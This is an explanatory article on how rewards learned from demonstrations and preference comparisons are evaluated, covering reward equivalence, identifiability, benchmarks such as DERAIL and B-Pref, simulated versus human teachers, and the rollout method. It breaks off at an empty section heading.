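# How to evaluate rewards learned from human behaviour: benchmarks and metrics

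## What it means for a learned reward to be right

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The rule that assigns the reward, called the reward function, is easy to write for a board game (one point for a win, nothing otherwise) but hard to write for most practical tasks. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to push a peg into a hole using only camera images. Even this simple task usually needs a reward learned from data, and in tasks that involve people, the users may be unable to specify what they want at all. In reward learning, an algorithm infers the reward function from what people do or choose, and a reinforcement learning program then learns to collect as much of the inferred reward as it can.

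Errors in an inferred reward can affect the behaviour of a program trained on it, so the reward needs to be checked. Comparing its values with those of a reference reward is not enough, because two rewards can differ in every value yet make exactly the same behaviour optimal, or agree almost perfectly yet make opposite behaviour optimal.

### The terms, on a small example

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process. An agent in state s takes an action a and moves to a next state s' with a fixed probability. The reward function R(s, a, s') assigns a number to each transition (s, a, s').

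Suppose a courier robot has to carry a parcel from a depot to an office, where the task ends. It can take the lift or the stairs. Half the time the lift goes straight to the office, and half the time it leaves the robot in a corridor. The stairs always lead to the corridor. From the corridor, the robot walks to the office. The true reward, meaning the reward that the evaluator treats as correct, is 10 for arriving at the office and 0 for everything else.

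A trajectory is one run through the environment, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it, with later rewards counting for less:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a run that goes straight to the office has a return of 10, and a run through the corridor has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, and its expected return is the average return over the trajectories it produces. "Always take the lift" has an expected return of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5, and "always take the stairs" has 9, so the lift policy is optimal. Regret is the true return lost by following one policy instead of a better one, so a robot that takes the stairs incurs a regret of 0.5. The policy ordering ranks all policies by expected return, including those that choose actions at random.

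### Two ways of inferring a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes demonstrations, say a hundred recorded runs in which a human operator steered the courier robot, and looks for a reward that would explain them. This requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person with a given reward acts. Skalse and Abate (2024) identify three standard models in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the simplest, the demonstrator acts optimally. Under Boltzmann rationality, the demonstrator takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the best expected return after taking action a in state s, and β sets how reliably the demonstrator chooses the better action. Under maximal causal entropy, the demonstrator gives up some return to keep the behaviour as random as possible. A Boltzmann-rational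 operator with β = 2 would take the lift in about 73% of runs, because Q* is 9.5 for the lift and 9 for the stairs. Using this model, an algorithm that observes 73% can infer the gap of 0.5 between the two actions, but not the values 9.5 and 9.

Preference comparisons ask less of the person, who need not perform the task at all, only look at two trajectories and pick the better one. People make mistakes in such judgements, and more of them when the two trajectories are close in value. A common way to model this, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, set out formally, makes the probability of choosing trajectory 2 over trajectory 1

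exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns. With β again at 2, a person who compares the direct lift ride (return 10) with the walk up the stairs (return 9) picks the lift ride about 88% of the time. The learning algorithm adjusts the reward until the choice probabilities it implies fit the choices that people made.

### Why comparing the numbers fails

Skalse and Abate use two short counterexamples to reject L2 distance as a measure of how far a learned reward is from the true reward. L2 distance is the standard way to add up the differences between the two when the true reward is available. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all transitions.

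Multiplying the true reward R by a positive constant c scales every expected return by c, so the ordering of policies stays the same, but the distance between R and c·R can be arbitrarily large. In the courier example, 100·R is about 1,400 from R, and the lift still has the higher return, 950 to 900. Rewards that are close together can also order policies in opposite ways. With ε = 0.001, ε·R and −ε·R are less than 0.03 apart, but switching from one to the other makes the lift the worse choice instead of the better one, and reverses the order of every other pair of policies that differ in value. A stricter or looser distance threshold would not help, because the measure errs in both directions. An evaluator needs to know which changes to a reward make no difference to behaviour, so that the comparison can ignore them.

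### Changes that leave behaviour alone

Positive scaling, the multiplication by c, is the easiest entry on the list. Potential shaping is less obvious. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied the practice of adding extra rewards during training to guide a learner, and asked which additions are harmless. Their answer was to choose any function Φ that gives a number, the potential, to each state, and to add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition. Along a trajectory the additions come to

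[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with the −γΦ(s₁) in the next, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. As T grows, the γᵀ term goes to zero if the potentials are bounded. The Φ(s₀) term depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not affect. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ordering of policies does not change.

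Suppose the courier's designer sets Φ to 2 in the depot, 20 in the corridor and 0 in the office. The shaped reward then gives the robot −10 for walking from the corridor into the office, even though that step earns the true reward, and +16 for reaching the corridor. Yet the expected return of each policy falls by exactly 2, the potential of the depot, to 7.5 for the lift policy and 7 for the stairs policy.

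In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to the reward for every transition is a special case of shaping, since a suitable constant potential produces it. This doesn't hold in tasks that end, because Skalse and colleagues require the potential to be zero in terminal states, which rules out that constant potential. In such tasks, an extra point per step would reward the agent for putting off finishing.

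Ng and his co-authors also proved the converse: any other addition may lead to suboptimal policies unless one assumes something further about the environment. Next-state redistribution is a change that becomes harmless once the evaluator makes such an assumption, namely that the transition probabilities are fixed. Skalse and colleagues introduced it under the name S'-redistribution. Two rewards differ by next-state redistribution if, for every state and action, the expected reward over the possible next states is the same under both:

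E[R₁(s, a, S')] = E[R₂(s, a, S')], with S' drawn from the environment's transition probabilities.

The lift is a simple example. Its true reward is 10 if it reaches the office and 0 if it stops at the corridor, an average of 5. A reward of 0 for the office and 10 for the corridor also averages 5, and the lift policy still has an expected return of 9.5. The definition also places no constraint on the reward of an impossible transition. The stairs never lead directly to the office, so a learned reward could assign a million to that transition without any effect. This freedom exists only if the reward depends on the next state, because if R depends only on the state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute.

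The table compares the three courier rewards. Its last two rows cover the case where the lift is repaired and reaches the office nine times in ten.

| | True reward | Shaped | Redistributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, lift, office | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Depot, lift, corridor | 0 | 16 | 10 |
| Depot, stairs, corridor | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Corridor, walk, office | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| L2 distance from the true reward | 0 | 30.3 | 14.1 |
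| Expected return: lift | 9.5 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| Expected return: stairs | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Lift, after the repair | 9.9 | 7.9 | 1.9 |
| Stairs, after the repair | 9 | 7 | 9 |

A reward of zero on every transition, under which every behaviour earns the same return, also has an L2 distance of 14.1 from the true reward. By this metric, it is as good as the redistributed reward and much better than the shaped one.

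### Two notions of equivalence

The repaired lift separates two senses in which a learned reward can be equivalent to the true one.

Two rewards R₁ and R₂ can be called equivalent if they have the **same optimal policies in every environment**, meaning for every choice of starting states and transition probabilities, with the states, actions and discount γ held fixed. They are equivalent in this sense if, for some positive number λ and some bounded potential Φ, R₂(s, a, s') = λR₁(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) on every transition. Gleave and colleagues use this definition, which allows the rewards to differ only by scaling and shaping.

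**Same policy ordering in one environment.** Under this criterion, the transition probabilities are also fixed, and the two rewards must rank all policies the same way. Skalse and Abate prove that this holds if and only if the rewards differ by some combination of scaling, shaping and next-state redistribution.

The shaped courier reward passes both tests. The redistributed one passes only the test of policy ordering in the original building. After the repair, it makes the stairs look far better than the lift, and a robot trained on it would lose 0.9 of true return. Whether that counts as an error depends on where someone means to use the reward. The discount also matters, because the potentials cancel only if training uses the same discount as the shaping. With γ = 0.7 instead of 0.9, the stairs come out ahead under the shaped reward in the table, 9 to 8.5, although the lift still has the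 higher true return.

### What behaviour cannot settle

Even unlimited demonstrations do not single out the true reward. Skalse and Abate show that if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational or follows the causal entropy model, the data identify the reward only up to shaping and next-state redistribution. The scale is recoverable only if β is known, since taking the lift 73% of the time fits a gap of 0.5 with β = 2 and a gap of 5 with β = 0.2 equally well. This ambiguity does not matter in the environment where the demonstrations took place, because all the rewards that fit the data order policies the same way. But if the transition probabilities or the discount change, the data no longer guarantee even that the learned reward has the right optimal policies.

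An optimal demonstrator reveals less, because perfect behaviour shows which actions are best but not how the others compare. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an agent that can reach three states. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A above C and C above B. As long as A is available, the agent goes there, and its behaviour does not reveal the error. If the way to A is blocked, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least. Recorded runs reveal even less, because an optimal demonstrator may never enter some parts of the environment, and the reward there is almost unconstrained.

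In theory, comparisons can do better. If people choose exactly as the formula above describes and the supply of answers is unlimited, Skalse and colleagues find that comparisons between whole trajectories determine the reward up to shaping with the same potential in every starting state, apart from transitions that no run can reach. Comparisons between arbitrary fragments of trajectories determine it on every possible transition. The result depends heavily on people making errors, because how often a person picks the worse option shows how much worse it is, whereas the choices of someone who never errs reveal only the order of the options. For example, returns of 10, 9 and 0 have the same order as returns of 10, 1 and 0, but an even gamble between the best and worst is worth 5, which is worse than the middle option in the first case and better in the second. If the environment has any randomness,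 the order alone may therefore fail to determine even the optimal policy.

All these results assume that the behavioural model is correct, but no model of human behaviour is exactly correct. Hyperbolic discounting, in which impatience is strongest for short delays, fits human choices better than the constant discount rate that IRL methods normally assume. People are also often sensitive to risk, while the models treat them as risk-neutral. According to Skalse and Abate's analysis, even a slight mistake about the discount rate or the transition probabilities can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. A wrong value of β changes only the scale of the inferred reward.

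Theoretical work from 2026 extends the ambiguity results, but the ambiguity remains. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis of demonstrators who favour randomness to continuous states and actions. It finds that, when rewards depend only on state and action, such a demonstrator's behaviour determines the reward only up to potential shaping and any change on state–action pairs that the demonstrator reaches with probability zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) recovers a set of rewards instead of a single one. It allows each of several imperfect demonstrators a bounded amount of suboptimality and keeps every reward that satisfies all the resulting constraints.

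Evaluators therefore have to decide which differences between rewards count before they measure any. By Skalse and colleagues' criterion, the data are good enough for a purpose if every reward that fits them gives the same result for that purpose. A team that will train one policy, in the environment where the data came from, needs only the right optimal policy, so it should not penalise a learned reward for redistribution. If training may stop at a policy that is good but not optimal, the reward also has to rank the other policies correctly. A team that plans to use the reward in a new building needs a stricter standard, under which the learned reward may differ from the true one only by scaling and shaping.

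### What the evaluator has to work with

The choice of test also depends on what the learned reward can be compared with. In a research benchmark, evaluators know the true reward because the benchmark's designers wrote it into the environment and hid it from the learning algorithm. Evaluators can canonicalise both rewards (rewrite them in a standard form that removes harmless differences) and measure the distance between them, or they can train a policy on the learned reward and measure its return under the true reward.

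Outside benchmarks, a true reward is rarely available, as Gleave and colleagues acknowledge, and often the evaluator has only human judgements. The evaluator can then check how well the learned reward predicts demonstrations or choices held back from training, or compare it with a stand-in reward fitted to a much larger collection of human data.

Some tasks have neither a written reward nor a fixed test set, so the only test is to have the trained agent attempt the task and have people judge what it did.

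## Test environments where the true reward is known

Most benchmarks for reward learning are simulated environments that already have a written reward, such as video games and robot simulators. Researchers hide this reward from the learning algorithm and use it to generate the data that people would otherwise supply. For a method that learns from demonstrations, they compute an optimal policy under the true reward and record its runs. For a method that learns from preference comparisons, they write a simulated teacher, a program that adds up the true reward over each of two segments (short stretches of a trajectory) and picks the one with the higher total. They usually score the learned reward by training a policy on it and measuring that policy's return under the true reward.

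In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran such tests with both a simulated teacher and real people. The simulated teacher answered immediately. The contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds per pair, so an experiment used between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The researchers also trained an agent on the true reward for comparison.

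Knowing the true reward gives the evaluator an exact target and lets anyone repeat the test easily. But the test assumes that the environment does not itself reveal the task and that people would choose roughly as the program simulating them does, and both assumptions often fail.

### DERAIL: small tasks that isolate one fault

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) is a suite of tasks that resemble software unit tests. Each task checks one ability or one known fault, and is small enough to run many times.

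| Task | What the agent has to do | What it tests | Maximum steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | Take a safe detour or gamble on a shortcut | Telling luck from choice | 5 |
| EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− | Carry on or end the episode, at +1 or −1 a step | Bias towards long or short episodes | 10 |
| NoisyObs | Reach the centre of a 5 × 5 grid, with 20 random numbers added to the observation | Ignoring irrelevant inputs | 15 |
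| Branching | Make ten correct choices in a row | Exploration | 10 |
| Parabola | Follow a randomly drawn curve | Continuous actions | 20 |
| LargestSum | Pick the half of a 50-number list with the larger sum | High-dimensional inputs | 1 |
| InitShift | Choose a branch from a start the demonstrator never used | A changed starting state | 2 |
| ProcGoal | Walk to a goal ten squares away on a large grid | Unfamiliar positions | 30 |
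| Sort | Sort four numbers by swapping them | Learning a general rule | 8 |

In RiskyPath, the shortcut leads to a goal worth 1 half the time and to a trap worth −100 the other half. Its expected reward on arrival is −49.5, but a lucky run reaches the goal sooner than the safe path does. Maximum entropy IRL, the predecessor of the causal entropy model, assumes that the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its return, as if the demonstrator could control chance outcomes. It scored poorly on this task, while the causal version scored well.

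InitShift tests whether a method can learn the right behaviour from a starting point that the expert's demonstrations don't cover. The demonstrator starts at the root of a small tree and always goes to the leaf worth 2. The learner starts on the other branch, where one leaf is worth 1 and the other −1, and no demonstration has visited either. All the methods that learn from demonstrations failed. Those whose rewards depended on the action did worse than random, because the demonstrator only took action 1, and here action 0 is correct. The preference learner, an implementation of Christiano and colleagues' method, succeeded because it could compare runs from the new start.

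That result reverses when the environment branches. With two options at each of ten steps, a random run reaches the reward about once in a thousand attempts (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The demonstration learners only have to copy the route, but the preference learner has to reach the goal by chance several times before its reward improves, because comparing two runs that both earn nothing gives it no information.

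Freire and colleagues ran each algorithm with 15 random seeds for 500,000 steps, without tuning and mostly with default settings. They rescaled the true return so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. Different implementations of the same algorithm gave very different results. On Parabola, one version of adversarial IRL came close to the expert, while another did worse than random. A published score therefore reflects the implementation as much as the algorithm.

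The suite also helped with diagnosis. On a 7 × 7 version of NoisyObs, the preference learner got a higher average return with 50 distracting numbers than with 5. Freire and colleagues suspected that it was comparing runs that were too similar, and that the noise added variety. They changed the program to take random actions 10% of the time when producing runs to compare. Its returns were then similar or higher on every task. This result does not show that the fix works on a real robot. They offer the suite as a complement to realistic benchmarks, which are slower and make it harder to trace a failure to its cause.

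### When the end of an episode reveals the task

The EarlyTerm tasks expose a problem in many larger benchmarks, where an episode ends when the agent fails, for example when a robot falls over. The agent then learns to avoid falling even from a reward that is the same on every step and contains no information about the task.

Suppose a walking robot earns a true reward of 1 for each step it stays upright. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps, and a clumsy policy falls at step 50. The table gives the undiscounted returns under the true reward and under two constant rewards. In the right-hand columns, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, and a robot that falls stays on the floor until the end.

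| Reward | Ends at fall: falls at 50 | Ends at fall: stays up | Fixed length: falls at 50 | Fixed length: stays up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 50 | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Constant +0.01 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Constant −0.01 | −0.5 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

If episodes end when the agent falls, an agent trained on a constant reward of +0.01 per step learns to stay up and can get the full true return of 1,000, while one trained on −0.01 learns to fall as soon as it can. Only the sign of the constant matters. If episodes have a fixed length, every policy has the same return under either constant, so a learned reward has to distinguish standing from lying down to be useful. The evaluator must also define a true reward that gives 1 only for upright steps, because giving 1 for every step would make all policies equally good.

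Some algorithms are biased towards rewards of one sign. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) trains a classifier to tell the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and turns the classifier's output into a reward. Freire and colleagues tested three GAIL implementations. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+, where long episodes are good, but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third showed the opposite pattern. An evaluator who used only one of these tasks would have given a biased implementation a high rating.

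The effect is also large on a standard benchmark. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, cite an experiment by Kostrikov and colleagues on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. With the classifier fixed so that every step earned log 2 (about 0.69), the agent reached a true return of 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's. Other agents' progress looks smaller when measured from this baseline. If a random policy earns almost nothing, an agent with a return of 1,500 is halfway from the random policy to an expert at 3,000, but only a quarter of the way from the constant-reward agent to the expert, (1,500 − 1,000) / (3,000 − 1,000).

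The documentation of imitation, an open-source library of reward-learning and imitation algorithms, strongly recommends testing only with fixed-length episodes, because when an episode ends can leak information about the reward. By default, the library stops with an error if a user tries to train GAIL, adversarial IRL or the preference method in an environment with variable-length episodes. According to the documentation, correcting an algorithm's bias towards positive or negative rewards does not solve the problem, because it only lets all algorithms exploit the leak equally well. The documentation allows exceptions, such as a robot hand solving a Rubik's cube in episodes that end if the robot falls, where the ending reveals little about the hard part of the task, but it says researchers should still disclose the leak. The paper on the library, *imitation* (2022), also warns that variable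 episode lengths have confounded earlier evaluations.

Fixed episode lengths do not remove every hint about the true reward. In many Atari games, an agent that plays badly gets stuck or dies, so reaching new screens usually requires playing well. Shah and colleagues note that agents trained only with a curiosity reward, and none from the game, tend to score highly in these games. Trivial-reward baselines should therefore include a novelty bonus as well as positive and negative constants.

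### B-Pref: simulated teachers that make mistakes

Early tests of preference learning used a teacher that always picked the segment with the higher true reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, replaced it with a program whose errors the evaluator can control. Given segments A and B, the program works as follows:

1. If neither segment earns at least δ_skip, it discards the question.
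2. If the two totals differ by less than δ_equal, it declares a tie.
3. Otherwise, it picks A with probability exp(βS_A) / (exp(βS_A) + exp(βS_B)), and B the rest of the time.
4. It reverses the choice with probability ε.

Here S = Σ wᴴ⁻ᵗ r_t, where r_t is the true reward at step t of the segment, H is the segment's length, and w is a weight that makes earlier steps count for less. The benchmark uses six teachers, the oracle and five imperfect ones that each differ from it in one setting.

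| Teacher | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, w = 1, no errors or thresholds | Always picks the higher total |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | Errs more often when the totals are close |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Gives the wrong answer one time in ten |
| Skip | δ_skip > 0 | Refuses to compare two poor segments |
| Equal | δ_equal > 0 | Calls close pairs a tie |
| Myopic | w = 0.9 | Judges mainly by the end of the clip |

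The short-sighted teacher can prefer a segment with a much lower true reward. In a 50-step segment, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight. If segment A earns 1 on each of its first 40 steps and 0 afterwards, and segment B earns 1 on each of its last ten steps and 0 before, the true totals are 40 and 10. The weighted totals are about 3.4 and 6.5, so this teacher prefers B.

The stochastic teacher's error rate depends on the scale of the reward. With β = 1 and segment totals of 30 and 29, it picks the better segment 73% of the time, but if the rewards are ten times larger, it almost never errs. The same β can therefore produce frequent errors in one environment and almost none in another. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem for skips and ties by setting the threshold to a tenth of what the current policy earns in an average segment. If the policy earns 400 over 1,000 steps,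 the threshold for a 50-step segment is 50/1,000 × 400 × 0.1 = 2, and it rises as the policy improves.

The tasks are two walking problems, with a two-legged and a four-legged simulated robot, and two manipulation problems, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. The main algorithm, PEBBLE, was allowed up to 2,000 questions in the walking tasks and up to 20,000 in the manipulation tasks. A simulated teacher is appealing because a person taking three to five seconds per answer would need 17 to 28 hours to answer 20,000 questions, and Lee and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times.

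The score for walking tasks is the agent's average true return divided by that of an agent trained on the true reward, and the score for manipulation tasks is the success rate. PEBBLE did better than a version of the method of Christiano and colleagues in most environments, but both often did badly with the mistake and stochastic teachers. Softening the labels, a common defence against errors, hardly helped. On the four-legged robot, the teachers that skipped questions or declared ties were more useful than the oracle, perhaps because the oracle's forced choices between nearly equal segments added little.

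B-Pref mainly ranks learning algorithms. To check the learned reward itself, Lee and colleagues plotted it against the true reward along runs of the trained policy and judged the two reasonably well aligned. They did not examine in depth whether the reward would still work with different dynamics or starting states. They also tuned every algorithm's settings separately for each environment, without saying what criterion they used. If a team tunes settings using the true return, the hidden reward influences the result, and someone without access to a true reward could not repeat the procedure.

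Later papers still use the simulated teachers. *RIME* (2024) adopted the same tie rule and factor of 0.1, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapted the five imperfect teachers to a setting where users approve or reject single segments.

### Replacing the simulated teacher with people

Studies that replaced the simulated teacher with people have found both better and worse results. Christiano and colleagues found that training on human feedback sometimes worked better than training on the true reward, perhaps because people rewarded progress before the game did. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) found people and the simulated teacher about equal in most games, with people better only in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Ibarz and colleagues attributed the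 worse results to people's attempts to reward intermediate progress, which distorted the learned reward, and in Montezuma's Revenge also to the game's sensitivity to labelling errors.

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) report the largest comparison. They recruited about 100 paid workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning, trained rewards on the workers' comparisons, and then trained policies offline (on recorded data, with no further interaction). The table compares the results with those for scripted labels and for the true reward. The first three rows use the offline algorithm IQL and a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

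| Test | True reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots, average | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Mazes, average | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Robot hand, average | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| Breakout, game score | 79.9 | 3.0 | 33.5 |
| Driving, left turn, success rate | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Driving, average success rate | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Crowd and scripted labels gave similar results in the walking tasks. In the left-turn task, crowd labels did better than even the designers' own reward, a formula with eight factors. But these results are averages over only three seeds, and which labels do better can depend on the rest of the system. With another offline algorithm, TD3BC, scripted labels scored higher on the walking robots when the reward network was simple (74.8 to 51.9), but crowd labels scored higher when it was a transformer (71.8 to 63.3). Yuan and colleagues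 also showed workers five examples labelled by experts and discarded the work of those who disagreed too often with an expert test set. In a trial on the left-turn task, these measures raised agreement with the experts to 98%. The labels therefore reflect the choices of instructed and screened workers, and untrained users may choose differently.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared scripted teachers with people on seven datasets. The average score fell from 78.6 with scripted teachers to 75.5 with people. On one walking dataset, the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8, but on a hopping dataset it rose from 105.7 to 109.3. Two of the manipulation datasets have identical scripted scores and identical spreads, which may be a copying error, so the average deserves some caution.

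Human and scripted teachers can also disagree over individual pairs even when the scores are similar. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports high rates of disagreement between them on all its tasks. In one example, the human labeller saw that a simulated ant was heading the right way through a maze, but the scripted teacher's label did not take this into account. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports that one competing method performed significantly worse with scripted labels than with human ones, although the paper's new method stayed ahead on average with both. A benchmark that uses only scripted labels can therefore overstate or understate the gap between two methods.

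Adding random errors to a simulated teacher does not close this gap. Random errors, such as one wrong answer in ten, average out as the teacher gives more answers, but if people consistently value something that the written reward omits, more answers will make the learned reward fit them better and the written reward worse. A method that has learned accurately from its teachers will then score worse on true return. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) notes that people also give less informative kinds of feedback than an oracle can, and much less of it.

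All of B-Pref's teachers judge segments by the sum of rewards, but people may also judge them by something else. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers taught people to compare segments of a delivery task by either that sum or regret. Learning from the people trained to use regret, with a preference model that also assumed regret, produced near-optimal rewards more often than learning from an untrained control group. Training people to use the sum did not bring a comparable benefit.

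Human studies can also show labellers the true reward. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), the interface displayed each segment's true return above the clip to help labellers decide between difficult pairs. The paper reports that most of its five labellers still preferred the lower-scoring segment in some kinds of comparison, because the higher-scoring one looked clumsy. Even so, labels from people who can see the true return are weak evidence of how a method would work if they couldn't.

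Researchers still rely on simulated answers. The main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) use only oracle labels. A supplementary test uses crowd labels from Yuan and colleagues, and the paper suggests that a mixture of conflicting preferences among the workers may be hard for its algorithms to capture.

### A checklist for building a test bed

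1. Give every episode the same length, and define the true reward for the steps after a failure or an early success.
2. Remove the reward from everything the learner receives, including any score counter on the screen. If people label the data, hide it from them too.
3. Train the same reinforcement learning algorithm on a constant positive reward, a constant negative reward and a novelty bonus, and report these scores next to the main result. Do this for offline tests as well, because a policy that stays close to good recorded runs may score well with almost any reward.
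4. Use the oracle teacher to find bugs, then test with teachers that err, skip, tie and judge short-sightedly. State how often the noisy teacher picks the worse segment, since β alone does not reveal this.
5. Have people label a sample of the same pairs, and report how often they agree with the simulated teacher and whether the ranking of methods changes.
6. Choose the learner's settings from defaults, from held-out comparisons or on separate environments. Compute the true return only once the settings are final, and report all the seeds.

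## Training a policy on the learned reward and measuring its return

The usual way to test a learned reward is to train a policy on it and measure the policy's true return. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method (a rollout is a run of a policy in the environment) and trace it to the earliest work on IRL. The score depends on the learned reward, the training algorithm and the environment, so it's easy to attribute an effect of the algorithm or environment to the reward.

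### The procedure

1. Freeze the learned reward, so that nothing in the later steps can change it.
2. Create a new policy with random initial weights and train it by reinforcement learning, using only the frozen reward.
3. Run the finished policy for many episodes, say 100, and average the true return.
4. Measure the true return of a policy that acts at random, and of an expert, usually a policy trained on the true reward with the same algorithm.
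5. Rescale the result, so that the random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1: score = (G_learned − G_random) / (G_expert − G_random).
6. Repeat the training with other random seeds and report the spread.

Rescaling returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1 can change how good a learned reward looks. Suppose a learned reward makes the courier robot take the stairs, for a true return of 9. The expert takes the lift and gets 9.5, so the robot seems to reach about 95% of expert performance. But a robot that chooses between lift and stairs by tossing a coin gets 9.25 on average. The rescaled score is therefore (9 − 9.25) / (9.5 − 9.25) = −1, which is as far below random as the expert is above it.

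Work on IRL often reports the expected value difference instead. If R is the true reward and R̂ the learned one, and π\*(R) and π\*(R̂) are optimal policies for each, then

EVD = G(π\*(R)) − G(π\*(R̂)),

where G is the expected return under the true reward. This is the regret of a policy that follows the learned reward perfectly. It is 0.5 for the robot on the stairs and 0 for any learned reward that leads to the lift. If the learned reward has several optimal policies, the answer depends on which one the evaluator picks. For a reward of zero everywhere, the EVD in the courier example could be 0 or 0.5, so an evaluator should report the average or the worst case.

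In a small environment, a program can compute both optimal policies exactly. In a larger one, a trained policy π̂ has to stand in for π\*(R̂), and the measured gap becomes

G(π\*(R)) − G(π̂) = EVD + [G(π\*(R̂)) − G(π̂)].

The term in brackets is the effect of imperfect training. It is positive if training fell short on a good reward. It can be negative if the reward is bad, because a half-trained policy may earn more true reward than one that has fully optimised the bad reward. Weak training can therefore make a learned reward look better or worse than it is.

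### Recent practice

The rollout method is still common. Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, learned rewards from recorded demonstrations on four simulated robots, fixed them, trained policies on them with soft actor-critic (SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm), and measured the average return on the same robots. Park also counted how many steps the policies needed to reach 90% of the expert's performance. With a single demonstration, BiCQL-ML did better than its rivals on three of the four robots. One rival was behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions without learning a reward, so the comparison ranks ways of producing a policy. It gives little evidence about whether the learned rewards would work anywhere else.

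In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained SAC policies on their learned rewards in mazes and a simulated kitchen, and counted successes. For two harder manipulation tasks, they instead checked whether the reward distinguished good trajectories from bad ones, in sets with equal numbers of each. They also compared the learned and true rewards on the same state–action pairs, and found an average Pearson correlation of 0.77, against 0.66 for adversarial IRL (AIRL), an older method that trains a reward and a policy in alternation. Calculating a raw correlation requires no policy training, but changes to a reward can lower the correlation even when they don't affect how it ranks policies. On the four transitions of the courier example, the shaped reward has a correlation of −0.80 with the true one,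 although both rank all policies identically.

In *Hybrid-AIRL*, Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026) name the lack of direct validation of the learned reward as a key limitation of earlier IRL work. They trained separate agents on each learned reward, with ten runs per algorithm. One task was two-player poker, where the true reward is the money won. An agent can profit against a random opponent just by raising every time, so a good return against one is weak evidence that the learned reward is good. They therefore had their agents play a million tournaments against an agent trained directly on winnings. Agents trained on AIRL's reward lost 693 thousandths of a big blind (the larger compulsory bet) per hand. Agents trained on the new method's reward won 96 thousandths per hand, and professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin. On tasks other than poker, the method can also fit its reward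 to true rewards recorded during the expert's runs. The true return is then no longer an independent check on the learned reward.

Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured regret after changing the environment. They learned a reward from an expert in a simulator of sepsis treatment, then altered the simulator's dynamics, the discount and the amount of randomness in the optimal policy.

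### A correct reward can score badly

Gleave and colleagues call it a false negative when the learned reward matches what the user wants but the training algorithm fails to optimise it. This can happen even with an exact copy of the true reward. In DERAIL's Branching task, for example, an agent may never come across the reward it should learn from.

In the poker experiment, agents trained on the learned reward beat agents trained on their winnings, even though winnings define success. Winnings arrive only at the end of a hand, whereas the learned reward gives feedback on each action. The return therefore depends on how easily an algorithm can learn from a reward as well as on whether the reward is right, and a score above 1 does not mean that the learned reward is better than the true one.

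A policy can also learn the wrong behaviour from a correct reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the right end of the level. An agent rewarded for getting the coin may learn only to run to the right. If an evaluator then moves the coin and the agent runs past it, the fault lies in the policy. To test the reward, the evaluator would have to train a new policy on levels where the coin's position varies.

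### A wrong reward can score well

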